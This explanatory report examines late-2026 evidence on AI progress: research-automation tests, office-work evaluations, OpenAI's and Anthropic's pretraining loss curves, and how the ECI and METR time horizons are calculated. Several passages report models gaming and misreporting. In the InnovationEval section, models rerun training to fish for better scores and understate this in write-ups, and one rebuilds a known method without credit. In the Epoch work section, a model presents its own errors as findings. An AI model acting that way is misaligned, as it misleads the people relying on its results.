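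Some newer models have already improved on the EBR-bench result. Ou reports in *AI can now learn from practice almost as much as humans* that Fable 5.2 and two versions of Google's Gemini 4, Neon and Carbon, got much better over ten games, which no earlier model had done. None of these is an OpenAI model, so this isn't direct evidence about GPT-6. It is still the clearest sign of a lag, because one generation of leading models failed to learn from practice and some of the next generation succeeded within months.

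However, ten games is little experience, and any board game result is weak evidence about whether a model with frozen weights could keep learning for years, which Byrnes doubts.

### Changing the weights in use

Some researchers are working on the weights themselves. *Reinforcement Learning via Self-Distillation* (2026) introduced a method called Self-Distillation Policy Optimization (SDPO). In ordinary reinforcement learning on checkable problems, the model gets a single score for each attempt, which doesn't reveal where the attempt went wrong. SDPO also uses feedback in words, such as the error message from a program that crashed. It works in three steps:

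1. The model attempts the task and receives the feedback.
2. The same model reads its attempt again with the feedback in its context. Knowing what went wrong, it now gives lower probabilities to the tokens that caused the error.
3. Training shifts the weights so that the model would give those better-informed probabilities without the feedback.

The model therefore gets a correction at every token and doesn't need a stronger model as its teacher. The method can also run while a model works on a single hard problem, and in that setting it found solutions about three times as fast as repeated independent attempts did.

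Updating a model's weights can specialise it for a narrow purpose, but learning one thing after another can still make it forget what it learned before. Researchers had hoped that a model trained on its own output would forget less, since that output stays close to what it already does. *Denser ≠ Better* tested this with SDPO, one such method. SDPO made models specialise faster but did not prevent forgetting, and it could collapse in situations unlike those in training.

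Releasing new models trained on more recent text is a slower way for companies to update their models' knowledge. This helps with public knowledge, but it does little for someone who wants a model to learn how their own office works.

### Inventing a training method

Epoch AI used SDPO, a post-training method recently developed by human researchers, as the target in InnovationEval, a test of whether a model can make a research discovery by itself. Epoch AI gave GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5 each 3,000 hours of GPU time, without internet access, to develop a new post-training method that beat a strong existing one (Owen and Bye, 2026, *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*). Neither model had seen the SDPO paper, so Epoch AI could compare their best efforts with the human researchers' work.

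On a generous reading, Sol's method produced 35% of SDPO's gain, but it also made training much slower. The figure fell to 15% when Epoch AI compared scores after similar amounts of time and counted only the parts of the method that the rules allowed. Even this improvement seems to have come from copying older methods. Epoch AI's figure for Fable 5 was 2%, effectively no improvement.

The models' write-ups made the results look better than they were. Both models repeated nearly identical training runs so that random variation would sometimes produce a higher score. Fable 5 described its reruns as "purely to fish for better checkpoints", but it mentioned them only in passing in its write-up, and Sol left them out of its own. A company using such a model as a researcher would have to check every result, which would use up some of the time it hoped to save.

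The 15% is easy to overinterpret because it comes from one task and the comparison is with a published success. Most human researchers told to invent something as good as SDPO would probably fail too. Kirgis and colleagues also note that Anthropic deliberately limited Fable 5's abilities in frontier AI research, which may have lowered its score.

More surprisingly, models struggled even when they had the answer. GPT-6 Astra and Fable 5.1 came out while Epoch AI was finishing the project, and both showed signs of having memorised details of SDPO. Astra got the highest score by partly rebuilding the method, without mentioning where it came from. Fable 5.1 tried to build it but stopped after several disappointing experiments. Fable 5 fell short of the original result even when Epoch AI gave it the text of the paper. Owen and Bye conclude that both having ideas and carrying them out are bottlenecks.

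Astra's higher score doesn't show that models are getting more inventive, because Astra started with the solution. Tests of this kind go out of date quickly because once a discovery is public, the next model may learn about it in training, and the testers need a new one.

### Answering an open research question

Kirgis and colleagues avoided this problem by using unpublished papers. In what they call a shadow evaluation, an AI agent gets the central question of one of these papers and tries to write its own paper. The original researchers then grade it as they would a conference submission. One question was about the "personas" that language models adopt and how to control them, and the other was how to detect when a certain kind of model is given data that no longer resembles its training data.

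The agents ran on Claude Opus 4.8. Each had six days, $3,000 of inference, GPU time for experiments and full access to the web. They did the engineering without help, including searching the literature, repairing broken GPU machines and running hundreds of experiments. Kirgis and colleagues had surveyed twelve collaborators beforehand, and nine of the eleven who answered a question about this had expected the agents to get stuck in errors they couldn't fix.

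The papers were poor, though. On a scale from 1 to 6, the original researchers gave one paper a 2 and the other a 1, and rejected both. They thought the agents' first ideas were reasonable, and recognised some as close to their own early approaches. But the agents tested these ideas on small or artificial datasets and dropped them when the results were weak. The agent working on personas had planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on an approach after five. The other agent tried a few signals that might detect a change in the data. When they failed, it wrote a paper arguing that no such signal existed, a conclusion the paper's reviewer called "a huge leap".

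The agents' AI reviewers raised many of the same objections as the human experts and never recommended acceptance in about fifteen rounds of self-review. The agents responded by narrowing their claims and adding caveats, but neither started over with a new approach. Both used less than half of their inference budget.

Kirgis and colleagues repeated one of the studies with GPT-5.6 Sol in OpenAI's harness and saw nearly all the same failures. Sol did find a real dataset, whereas the earlier agent had relied mostly on artificial changes. But it spent its whole $3,000 budget in just over two days, mostly on trying out ideas, and left little for the paper.

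This is good evidence that a well-equipped agent in mid-2026 could do research engineering and still do bad research. But the test covers only two questions, and the graders knew an AI had written the papers. Kirgis and colleagues also disclose that some of them are known for doubting that AI will soon improve itself without limit, which could have affected how they designed the test and read the logs. More importantly, they didn't test a GPT-6 model.

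### Choosing experiments

*TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) gives a much more favourable picture of what models can do in research. It is designed to measure how well a model chooses experiments, separately from how well it writes code, so it splits the work between two agents. The "Researcher", which is the model under test, describes an experiment in words. The "Coder", which is always Claude Opus 4.8, runs it and reports the results. The Researcher then decides what to try next.

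There were eight tasks, such as choosing training text or fine-tuning a model, and each attempt could use up to 40 hours on one GPU. Jaffe and Sherburn also recruited 24 human experts, some of whom had recently worked at OpenAI or Google DeepMind. At least two attempted each task with the same Coder and the same budget, but without AI help in designing experiments. The best human attempt on each task became the standard of comparison:

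compute multiplier = GPU time the expert needs to reach a score / GPU time the model needs to reach the same score

Claude Opus 5.5 had a multiplier of 2.3, at about a thirtieth of the experts' average cost. The estimate is imprecise because it is based on only eight tasks (95% confidence interval: 1.15 to 4.37). Among the leading models, the multiplier had doubled about every three months since December 2025, compared with every 14 months before that.

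Final scores improved more slowly. Relative to the experts' scores, they had doubled about every 14.6 months throughout, with no acceleration. Both trends can be right because progress on a task usually slows down. Suppose an expert reaches 95% of their final score after 20 hours and needs another 20 hours for the last 5%. A model that scores about 5% higher at every point would match the expert's final result in 20 hours. Its compute multiplier would be 2, although its final result would be only 5% better.

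The choice of measure affects forecasts. When Jaffe and Sherburn put the faster trend into an existing model of AI progress, its median date for superintelligence (AI far more capable than people) moved from mid-2030 to late 2028. They call this substitution naive because it assumes that the eight tasks represent research at the leading companies and that the trend will continue.

Opus 5.5 succeeded at a part of research that the rejected papers had suggested was very hard for models. But *TasteVal* gives the model a score, which Kirgis and colleagues did not. The Researcher saw how each submission did on a validation set, so it knew whether the last experiment had helped. Jaffe and Sherburn chose tasks that are easy to check and give quick feedback. The agents writing papers had to decide for themselves what would count as an answer, and whether a failed experiment meant that the idea was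 bad or the experiment too small. Opus 5.5 is also newer than Opus 4.8, so some of the difference may be progress between models.

### Choosing questions

Several other tests cover the choice of research question, which *TasteVal* leaves out. Researchers at Anthropic built one from 92 pairs of proposals for AI safety research, with experts' preferences as the correct answers. They estimate that other human researchers would agree with those preferences 77% of the time. Fable 5 agreed 60% of the time, compared with 50% for random guessing.

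In *Can AI Out-Research My PhD Advisor?*, Hall and Myers (2026) compared models' work with the published work of a leading political scientist. The newest models designed better studies than he had, but mostly failed to pick better questions.

Zhong, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *IdeaTaste*, found almost the opposite weakness, with models matching researchers on broad directions but falling far behind on concrete approaches. They gave six models the scientific literature as it stood in 2025 and compared over 90,000 of the models' proposals with what researchers published in 2026. Part of the gap may be due to the scoring, which credits a proposal for resembling what researchers went on to do, so a good idea that nobody else had would count as a miss.

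Models showed uneven research judgement in all of these tests, but the weak part differed from test to test, so it's hard to name a single ability that models lack. The failures could equally come from several smaller weaknesses that vary by field.

### Ordinary work

Epoch AI also tested models on its own staff's work. In the October round, six models attempted 11 tasks, such as designing graphics and drafting short articles (Mantell and Stewart, 2026, *The Epoch Brief*). Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra did best (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026, *We tried to automate Epoch*). On average, their work met 65% of the requirements that Epoch AI sets for its employees.

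Every piece of work would have gone back for correction, and the easier requirements may account for most of the points, so a score of 65% doesn't mean that a model can do 65% of the job. In one task, Astra ran a small experiment on other models and set their token limit too low, so 22% of the runs produced no answer. It then presented these failures as an important finding about those models' abilities. The models generally did better at coding and data analysis than at work that required judgement.

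*How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, November 2026) found that none of six models met the staff standard on any task. GPT-6.2 Astra again averaged 65%, and Fable 5.2 scored 17 points higher. The two models are roughly level on the ECI, so the benchmarks behind that index evidently don't measure much of what Epoch AI needs from its staff. On research tasks, models tended to reuse existing ideas and stick with their first attempt.

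No model met the standard on any task, partly because of how Epoch AI chose the tasks. It had removed a basic chart-making task because Fable 5.1 usually did it acceptably on the first try, and Epoch AI now partly automates that work. If testers drop each task once a model can do it, the remaining tasks will always be ones that models fail, no matter how many jobs the models take over.

An agent that fails to complete a project perfectly may also have done most of the steps correctly. Ai2 (2026), a non-profit research institute, tested agents on turning a research idea into working code and a written report. Its best agent often got 60–70% of the steps right but finished only 3% of the projects perfectly. A project with eight independent steps, each with a 65% chance of success, would also come out perfect about 3% of the time, so errors on individual steps could explain the low figure without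 a special inability to do whole projects. But a model with better judgement would notice a failed step and go back, which the agents in the shadow evaluation rarely did.

### Is the gap growing or closing?

Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Arvind Narayanan, who all worked on the shadow evaluations, argue in "The missing quadrant in responses to AI" (November 2026) that there is a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on tasks that can be checked and on open-ended ones. They call AI transformative and expect its capabilities to keep improving quickly, but they think the pace of its effects will depend more on changes in people and organisations than on capability.

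The grading difficulty that Kruer described is a plausible reason for such a gap, because companies can give models much more practice at work that a program can check.

AI graders might change this. The reviewers in the shadow evaluation spotted many of the papers' real faults, even though the agents couldn't fix them. If a model can recognise good research more reliably than it can produce it, a company could train models on its judgements. However, Kirgis and colleagues had no good AI-written paper to test the reviewers on, so a reviewer that rejected everything would have looked just as accurate. Epoch AI's November results also showed that the models preferred their own work to better work by people. Training against a grader with that bias could make the weakness worse.

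Models can keep improving on open-ended tasks even as the gap between their scores on those tasks and on checkable ones grows. If a model's score on checkable tasks rises from 50% to 95% while its score on open-ended tasks rises from 30% to 65%, the gap grows from 20 points to 30, although the open-ended score has more than doubled. Comparing old and new models on the same weakness is a more useful way to tell whether they are still improving.

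| Weakness | Earlier models | Later models |
|---|---|---|
| Learning a board game from practice | No improvement after 30 games | Three models improve substantially over 10 games |
| Work at Epoch AI, Anthropic's models | Fable 5.1: 65% | Fable 5.2: 82% |
| Work at Epoch AI, OpenAI's models | GPT-6 Astra: 65% | GPT-6.2 Astra: 65% |
| Inventing a training method | GPT-5.6 Sol: 15% of the human gain | No fair comparison, because later models knew the answer |
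| Answering an open research question | Opus 4.8: two papers rejected | GPT-5.6 Sol: nearly all the same failures |

The first two rows look like a lag. In February, when the Epoch AI researcher Anson Ho tried to hand his own work to AI, it failed at all of it. By autumn the best models met most of the requirements on a wider set of tasks. Hong and colleagues don't present the February attempt as part of the same series, so the comparison is only rough. The October and November averages are closer together in time and method, but small changes to the tasks could account for part of the 17-point gain between them.

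OpenAI's two scores are flat, but the models came out only eleven weeks apart, which is too short a time to show that progress has stalled. OpenAI's models have improved at office-like work that a program can check. On OSWorld 2.0, a test of operating a computer, OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra scored 72.6% and took about 40 minutes per task, compared with 65.7% and about 75 minutes for GPT-5.6 Sol.

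The strongest evidence of a missing ability would be scores that stay near zero from one generation to the next, and none of these results shows that. The models usually get a good part of each task right. On current evidence, a lag is a better explanation than a missing ability for the results on short-term learning and ordinary office work. There is too little evidence to decide about open-ended research, because nobody has repeated a shadow evaluation with a GPT-6-generation model. For learning over months or years, there isn't yet a trend to examine.

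Better evidence may come slowly. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) warn in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the abilities relevant to AI research are also getting harder to measure. Shadow evaluations need unpublished papers and days of expert grading for each result. Kirgis and colleagues plan to run more of these evaluations with newer models, including Opus 5 and Fable 5.

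## Did pretraining stop improving before GPT-6?

OpenAI's base models got hardly any better at predicting text between GPT-4 in March 2023 and GPT-5.2 in December 2025, then improved quickly in 2026. The earlier lack of progress could have been the stall in loss that some people had predicted, or it could have happened because OpenAI failed to complete the larger training runs that would have lowered the loss.

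### Orion and GPT-4.5

In November 2024, The Information reported that OpenAI's next large model, code-named Orion, was a smaller advance on GPT-4 than GPT-4 had been on GPT-3. Some employees thought it wasn't reliably better than its predecessor at writing code. Bloomberg reported a few days later that Orion had fallen short of OpenAI's hopes, and that Google and Anthropic were having similar trouble with their next models. Reuters published Sutskever's remark about flattening gains the same week.

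These reports were about how good the models seemed to the people using them. They didn't show whether Orion's loss was higher than the scaling law predicted, or whether the loss was as predicted but the model was less useful than people had expected. In December, The Wall Street Journal also reported that OpenAI had done at least two large training runs for the model, each lasting months, and had run into new problems each time.

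OpenAI released Orion as GPT-4.5 on 27 February 2025. Altman called it "a giant, expensive model" and warned that it wouldn't do especially well on benchmarks. In its launch figures, OpenAI compared it with GPT-4o and o3-mini, a small reasoning model.

| Test | GPT-4o | GPT-4.5 | o3-mini |
|---|---|---|---|
| Competition mathematics (AIME 2024) | 9.3% | 36.7% | 87.3% |
| Graduate-level science questions (GPQA) | 53.6% | 71.4% | 79.7% |
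| Short factual questions (SimpleQA) | 38.2% | 62.5% | 15.0% |

GPT-4.5 did much better than GPT-4o on all three tests, and it answered far more factual questions correctly than o3-mini. But o3-mini did better in mathematics and science and cost a small fraction as much. OpenAI charged developers $75 per million input tokens for GPT-4.5, thirty times what it charged for GPT-4o. In April it announced it would withdraw GPT-4.5 from its developer service in July.

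OpenAI then put more of its effort into reinforcement learning for o3 and GPT-5. The scores support the conclusion that in early 2025 a company got more improvement per dollar by teaching a small model to reason than by pretraining a very large one. They don't support the broader conclusion, which many people drew from the cool reception of GPT-4.5, that pretraining had stopped producing better models.

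### OpenAI's loss figures

Outsiders couldn't check how the loss had changed until 22 November 2026, when Pachocki published figures going back to GPT-3.5. OpenAI had measured every base model on the same held-out sample of its own code. The first two figures below come from overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026), and the rest from 机器之心.

| Model | Release | Loss on OpenAI's code |
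|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 2022 | about 0.99 |
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | about 0.91 |
| GPT-4o | May 2024 | 0.904 |
| GPT-4.5 | February 2025 | 0.876 |
| o3 | April 2025 | 0.902 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | November 2026 | 0.761 |
| Internal model | Not released | 0.732 |

These losses are much lower than Chinchilla's 1.94, partly because code is more predictable than ordinary prose. If they are in nats per token, as Raschka's explanation of the chart implies, GPT-4 gave the correct next token an average probability of about 40%, and GPT-6.2 Astra gives it about 47%. This difference compounds over a passage, so Astra would give the exact text of a typical 100-token stretch of code about three million times the probability that GPT-4 gave it. According to Pachocki's post, a model with a loss of about 0.76 began producing groundbreaking results in mathematics.

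Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) analysed the figures for METR in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*. They fitted two connected straight lines to the 13 models in OpenAI's series, leaving out the unreleased internal model. The loss fell by 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by 0.156 a year after that, which is 7.1 times as fast. Going from GPT-4's 0.91 to 0.76 would take almost seven years at the first rate and just under one year at the second.

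The figure of 7.1 is imprecise. Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026) reports that METR has since given a range of 4 to 10 times, depending on how one fits the trend. The second line covers only about nine months, and the first averages two very different periods. The loss fell by 0.08 between GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, but by only 0.008 in the 25 months from GPT-4 to o3, or about 0.004 a year.

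The flat stretch also contains fewer pretraining runs than points. GPT-4o and o1 both have a loss of about 0.904, and o3's is 0.902, so the three probably share a base model or use nearly identical ones. OpenAI was more likely giving one base model different post-training than repeatedly failing to lower the loss, as a chart that counts the models separately would make it seem. GPT-4.5, the one model from this period that OpenAI is known to have pretrained at much larger scale, did have a lower loss.

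### Could the measurement be misleading?

Toby Ord, an Oxford philosopher who writes about risks to humanity's future, worries that the curve's shape is an artefact of how OpenAI measured the loss. Don't Worry About the Vase doubts this but accepts that it is possible, and notes that OpenAI calls the sample of held-out code small.

Chance is unlikely to explain the fall of 0.143 from GPT-4o to GPT-6.2 Astra. If the sample has only 100,000 tokens and the errors on individual tokens typically differ from the average by about 2 nats, the average would have a random error of about 2/√100,000, or 0.006. The real error would be larger, since tokens in the same file aren't independent. But all the models were tested on the same files, which removes much of the luck from comparisons between them.

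A more serious problem is that code may be unrepresentative. Ord has pointed out that companies now train their models more heavily on code, so a test on code could exaggerate how much their pretraining has improved overall. Suppose a developer triples the code in the training text without enlarging the model. If other text didn't help the model predict code, the scaling formula with the corrected Chinchilla constants implies that the penalty for limited data would shrink by roughly a third on code, while predictions of other text might not improve at all. Newer models may also have learned programming libraries that hardly existed when OpenAI trained GPT-4, which would help them predict recent code.

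Ivanov replies with evidence from 19 open-weight models. He measured their loss on web text, code and a miscellaneous set, using only material written after all the models' training data ended. Models that did well on one kind of text generally did well on the others, though the correlation was weaker between some individual datasets. Ivanov concludes that OpenAI's choice of code doesn't matter much.

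This reply only partly answers the objection. Ivanov's models ranged from 8 billion to a trillion parameters, and larger models tend to predict every kind of text better. This wide range of sizes could produce a strong correlation even if a change in the training mix had shifted some models' loss on code by several hundredths. OpenAI could answer the objection directly by publishing the same curve for ordinary prose.

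Another objection is that OpenAI may not have corrected the published losses for a change of tokenizer, the program that cuts text into tokens. With GPT-4o, OpenAI moved to a tokenizer with about 200,000 different tokens, twice as many as before. A larger vocabulary contains longer tokens, so the same file becomes fewer tokens, and each is harder to guess. Suppose a model makes a total error of 910 nats on a file of 1,000 tokens, for a loss of 0.91 nats per token. If a new tokenizer cuts the file into 950 tokens, the same total error gives a loss of 0.96. A successor using the new tokenizer would need a total error 5% lower than the first model's just to match its loss of 0.91.

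The tokenizer change could therefore have hidden some progress between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, making the early part of the curve look too flat. Another tokenizer change can't easily explain the later fall from GPT-4o's 0.904 to Astra's 0.761. Without better predictions, OpenAI would have needed a tokenizer that split the same code into 19% more tokens, reversing the direction of its previous change.

The loss also depends on how a developer ends a pretraining run. Developers usually lower the learning rate towards the end, which reduces the loss. Kaplan argues that a company could change this last stage, or train the model partly on objectives other than next-token prediction, and get a worse loss without weakening the finished model. He raises this as a problem for using loss to limit AI development, but it also matters for comparing models from different years. There is no sign that OpenAI finished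 its recent runs differently from its older ones, but if it did, part of the apparent improvement could come from that.

Each of these effects could explain part of the curve's shape, and together they make METR's ratio uncertain. But only an unlikely combination of them would produce the whole fall of 0.143. The best remaining reason for doubt is that METR's researchers found no bend in capability indices to match the one in the loss. They think this may be because models also differ in how well they use longer answers, as Techkoll reports.

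### Anthropic's curve

Kaplan published Anthropic's losses on 4 December 2026. 机器之心 gives these values:

| Model | Date | Loss on Anthropic's text |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 1 | March 2023 | 0.313 |
| Claude 3 Opus | February 2024 | 0.295 |
| Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet | June 2024 to February 2025 | 0.279 |
| Mythos Preview | April 2026 | 0.250 |
| Fable 5 | June 2026 | 0.250 |
| Fable 5.1 | August 2026 | 0.248 |
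| Opus 5.5 | September 2026 | 0.243 |
| Fable 5.2 | Autumn 2026 | 0.237 |
| Internal model | November 2026 | 0.225 |

*Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve* (Faisal, 2026) explains that only the shapes of Anthropic's and OpenAI's loss curves are comparable, because each company measures loss on its own text and in its own units. Anthropic's lower losses therefore don't show that its models are better at prediction.

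The two labs' trends differ most in the years when OpenAI's loss was nearly flat. From March 2023 to February 2025, Anthropic's loss fell by 0.034, or about 11%. Over a similar period, OpenAI's fell by less than 1% from GPT-4 to o3, or by 4% if we count GPT-4.5. Some of Anthropic's progress may have been catching up, since Claude 1 was weaker than GPT-4. Anthropic's loss also stayed the same across three successive versions of Sonnet. Still, over the whole period, Anthropic's base models improved while OpenAI's mostly didn't.

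The 2026 acceleration is also much weaker in Anthropic's figures. Between February 2025 and April 2026, the loss fell at an average rate of 0.025 a year. From April to the internal model of November, it fell at a rate of 0.043 a year, less than twice as fast. According to Techkoll, METR thinks Anthropic's loss has probably fallen faster in 2026, but that the acceleration is less clear than OpenAI's, partly because OpenAI's curve was so flat beforehand.

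Even this modest acceleration depends largely on a model that Anthropic hasn't released. From Mythos Preview to Fable 5.2, the loss fell by 0.013 in roughly half a year, or 0.026 a year, hardly faster than before. Adding an internal model to a series of released ones can exaggerate recent progress, because it appears on the chart months earlier than it would at release. METR left such a model out of its fit for OpenAI and still found a sharp bend.

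If language models in general had reached a limit in next-token prediction, Anthropic should have been stuck too. Google also seems to have kept improving its pretraining, though it hasn't published comparable losses. When Google released Gemini 3 in November 2025, Oriol Vinyals, one of Gemini's leaders, credited both better pretraining and better post-training, and wrote that there were "no walls in sight". The main cause of the flat years was therefore probably specific to OpenAI.

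### Why OpenAI's loss fell so fast in 2026

gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, offers a simple explanation, which is that OpenAI was catching up. By this account the company failed to scale up pretraining for about two years, while its researchers kept finding improvements and it kept adding computing power. Once it had fixed its problems, it could use all of this at once.

The timing fits reasonably well with OpenAI having done a larger pretraining run after Spud, a base model from around March 2026 that Greg Brockman described as bringing together two years of research. gw guesses that the model behind the Navier–Stokes proof was either GPT-6.2 Astra or an internal model built on the same pretraining run. That run would then have come five or six months after Spud. Outsiders estimate that the largest runs take three or four months, so OpenAI had time for at least one.

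Press reports also support the idea that OpenAI had technical trouble. In late 2025, The Information reported that the company was fixing faults in its pretraining with a new model codenamed Shallotpeat. Spud can't account for the entire change, because Don't Worry About the Vase observes that the loss had already begun to improve with GPT-5.3, so OpenAI seems to have recovered in stages. GPT-5.5's loss was only about the same as that of GPT-4.5, released more than a year earlier.

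gw doesn't claim that this explanation is definitely true, but calls it the hypothesis to beat and criticises METR for leaving it out of the report. If gw is right, neither of METR's two rates describes OpenAI's underlying progress. From GPT-4 to GPT-6.2 Astra, the loss fell by about 0.149 in 44 months, or 0.041 a year. Research may have been advancing at roughly that pace throughout, with most of the benefit reaching the base models only at the end. The rate of 0.156 a year should then drop once OpenAI has used up its backlog.

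There is no sign yet that pretraining has stopped improving. In the month OpenAI released Astra, it had an internal model with a loss of 0.732, which was 0.029 lower than Astra's. If Astra's base model existed by early September, as gw's guess implies, the internal model followed within about three months. Loss would then have fallen at a rate of at least 0.1 a year, still much faster than the long-run average, though two models are too few to establish a trend.

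**Larger runs alone** can't explain the fall in loss. GPT-4.5 used about ten times GPT-4's compute and lowered the loss by 0.034. GPT-6.2 Astra lowered it by another 0.115. Even if every tenfold increase in compute kept producing the same gain, a drop that large would have required about 2,400 times GPT-4.5's compute. If the new tokenizer made GPT-4.5's gain look half its true size, the figure would still be about 50 times. OpenAI can't have increased its largest run by a factor of thousands in under two years, and even a fiftyfold increase would be surprising.

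So OpenAI must have got more out of each operation, through better algorithms (including the network's design and the rule for adjusting its parameters), better training text or both. The scaling formula describes what happens when a developer enlarges a model without changing the algorithms or the quality of the text. Improving either changes the formula's constants. Improvements that halved both the penalty for limited parameters and the penalty for limited text would help about as much as a hundredfold increase in compute.

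Anthropic's experience shows that better methods can matter this much. It reached its 2026 pretraining losses even though most of the Claude models it released that year each took less than 10²⁶ operations to train. Kaplan says algorithmic progress has been so fast that a model's loss is now a much better guide to its ability than its training compute. Better data probably helped too. Raschka expects some of the gains in pretraining to come from unglamorous decisions such as how much code to include in the training data. No public evidence separates the contributions of algorithms and data, and the distinction isn't always clear, since companies also use compute to have models write or select training text.

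AI itself may have sped up the research. According to EconoTimes' *METR Finds Anthropic Benchmark Progress Accelerated 1.9-Fold Since October 2025* (2026), METR estimated that scores on Anthropic's version of the ECI had been rising 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before. METR thought AI had probably caused much of this but found no decisive evidence. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence its assessors had found most informative, and that much of it was open to several interpretations.

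This assessment measured finished models, so it can't show how much AI helped with pretraining. There is reason to doubt that AI assistance caused most of the bend in OpenAI's curve, because both companies had capable models to help their researchers, but only OpenAI's loss began falling several times as fast. AI assistance better explains the smaller acceleration that the two companies seem to share. It could still have helped OpenAI more if the company had more unfinished engineering work for agents to do.

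### A failed law or unfinished runs?

Testing a scaling law requires training a larger model with similar methods and comparing its loss with the law's prediction. GPT-4.5 is the only model in OpenAI's published series that comes close to this, because people have a rough idea of how much more compute it used than GPT-4.

GPT-4.5 may have fallen somewhat short of the predicted improvement. If a hundredfold increase in compute halves the reducible loss, a tenfold increase removes about 29% of it. OpenAI has since trained a model with a loss of 0.732, which is 0.178 lower than GPT-4's, so GPT-4's reducible loss was at least 0.178. With ten times the compute, GPT-4.5 should therefore have lowered the loss by at least 0.052. It lowered it by 0.034, at most two thirds of the predicted amount.

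This is weak evidence against the law. Hoffmann and colleagues fitted their constants to models trained on general text, and those constants may be wrong for OpenAI's code. If the new tokenizer cut that code into just 2% fewer tokens, that would hide the smallest shortfall consistent with these figures. The bugs and interruptions that the press reported, or a shortage of good text, could also have made the run less effective than expected for its compute. None of these would mean that larger models had stopped predicting better.

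The scaling law therefore probably held during the flat years. OpenAI made one much larger model, and its loss went down. The company then found the model too expensive for what it could do, put more effort into reinforcement learning, and seems to have struggled to get its next pretraining runs to work. It is unclear how much of the delay was a choice, since trouble with large runs would also give OpenAI more reason to use its compute elsewhere.

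Pretraining improved again in 2026, so people who concluded from GPT-4.5 that it was finished were wrong. But the recovery doesn't prove that scale alone would have been enough. OpenAI's pretraining loss fell far more than extra compute could plausibly explain, so the company needed better methods as well as larger runs.

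## Did measured capabilities level off between GPT-4 and GPT-6?

Scores on the two best-known measures of AI ability, the ECI and METR's time horizon, kept rising from GPT-4 until just before GPT-6, and they rose faster after reasoning models arrived in late 2024. They came closest to a plateau after GPT-4's release, when almost a year passed before any model beat it. But both measure ability less directly than their charts suggest, so interpreting the scores requires knowing how the measures work.

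### How Epoch AI calculates the ECI

A single benchmark can't track progress for long. *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) gives the example of MMLU, a test of general knowledge. GPT-3 scored 43.9% on it in 2020 and GPT-4 scored 86.4% in 2023. Since 2024, leading models have all scored between 88% and 93%. About 6.5% of the questions contain errors, so a model can't do much better without cheating. A chart of MMLU scores would therefore show a plateau caused by the test itself.

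The ECI gets round this by joining many benchmarks together. Epoch AI assumes that a model's score on each benchmark follows an S-shaped curve:

score = σ(α × (C − D)), where σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^−x)

C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty, and α sets how sharply the benchmark separates weaker models from stronger ones. The table shows scores for an invented benchmark with an α of 0.2.

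| Model's capability compared with the benchmark's difficulty | Score |
|---|---|
| 10 points below | 12% |
| 5 points below | 27% |
| Equal | 50% |
| 5 points above | 73% |
| 10 points above | 88% |
| 15 points above | 95% |

Epoch AI starts with only the scores and uses a computer to find the values of C, D and α that together best reproduce them. Models tested on both an old benchmark and a new one link the two, which puts GPT-4 and GPT-5.5 on one scale even if no single test suits both. Epoch AI sets the size of a point by convention, with Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150, so ten points is half the distance between those two models.

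If ECI scores rise in a straight line over time, the odds of a right answer on any given benchmark multiply by the same factor every year. On the invented benchmark, that factor would be about 3 at 6 points a year and about 16 at 14 points a year.

### How METR calculates a time horizon

METR's test suite has 228 tasks, mostly in software, which take skilled people between about a second and 30 hours. METR times people on a task and averages the successful attempts. If it has no successful attempt, a researcher estimates the time. Each model usually tries each task eight times, and each attempt either passes or fails. METR then fits a curve for each model:

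chance of success = σ(β × (log h − log t))

Here t is how long the task takes a person, and β sets how quickly the model's success rate falls as tasks get longer. The time horizon, h, is the task length at which the model succeeds half the time. If β is 1, the odds of success are h/t. A model with a horizon of three hours would then complete 75% of one-hour tasks, 50% of three-hour tasks and 25% of nine-hour tasks.

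Real curves can be flatter than this. Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, had a horizon of about 12 hours at 50% reliability but only a little over one hour at 80%.

METR usually plots horizons on a logarithmic scale, where a straight line means that each doubling takes the same time. People often misread the chart, and one of the main researchers behind the measure stresses in METR (2026) that a horizon isn't how long an AI can work alone, since models usually finish a task much faster than people do. Horizons also vary widely between kinds of work. Those for operating a computer by sight were 40 to 100 times shorter than those for software, and Claude Sonnet 4.5's horizon for making coffee in the real world was about two minutes.

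### What the two measures recorded

The ECI scores below come from Epoch AI's data of 1 September 2026, two days before OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra. The time horizons come from Lee.

| Model | Release | ECI | Time horizon |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 126.2 | 4 minutes |
| GPT-4o | May 2024 | 128.8 | |
| o1 (full version) | December 2024 | 142.7 | 40 minutes |
| o3 | April 2025 | 147.1 | |
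| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 150.0 | 3 hours |
| GPT-5.2 | December 2025 | 153.3 | About 6 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 155.0 | 12 hours |
| GPT-5.5 | April 2026 | 158.7 | |
| Claude Fable 5 | June 2026 | 162.5 | |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | July 2026 | 161.1 | |

Epoch AI fits its trends only to models that set a new record on release. The record rose by about 6 points a year before reasoning models and has risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024. It also jumped by nearly 5 points when the first reasoning models came out. At the old pace, the record wouldn't have reached Fable 5's score until 2029. Ivanov, writing in late November, attributes a steeper trend of 16.6 points a year to Epoch AI.

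In early 2024, an observer could reasonably have concluded that capabilities had leveled off. In Epoch AI's data, no model beat GPT-4 until Claude 3 Opus did almost a year later, by only 0.3 points. OpenAI's GPT-4o, released 14 months after GPT-4, scored 2.6 points higher, which was well within the margin of error.

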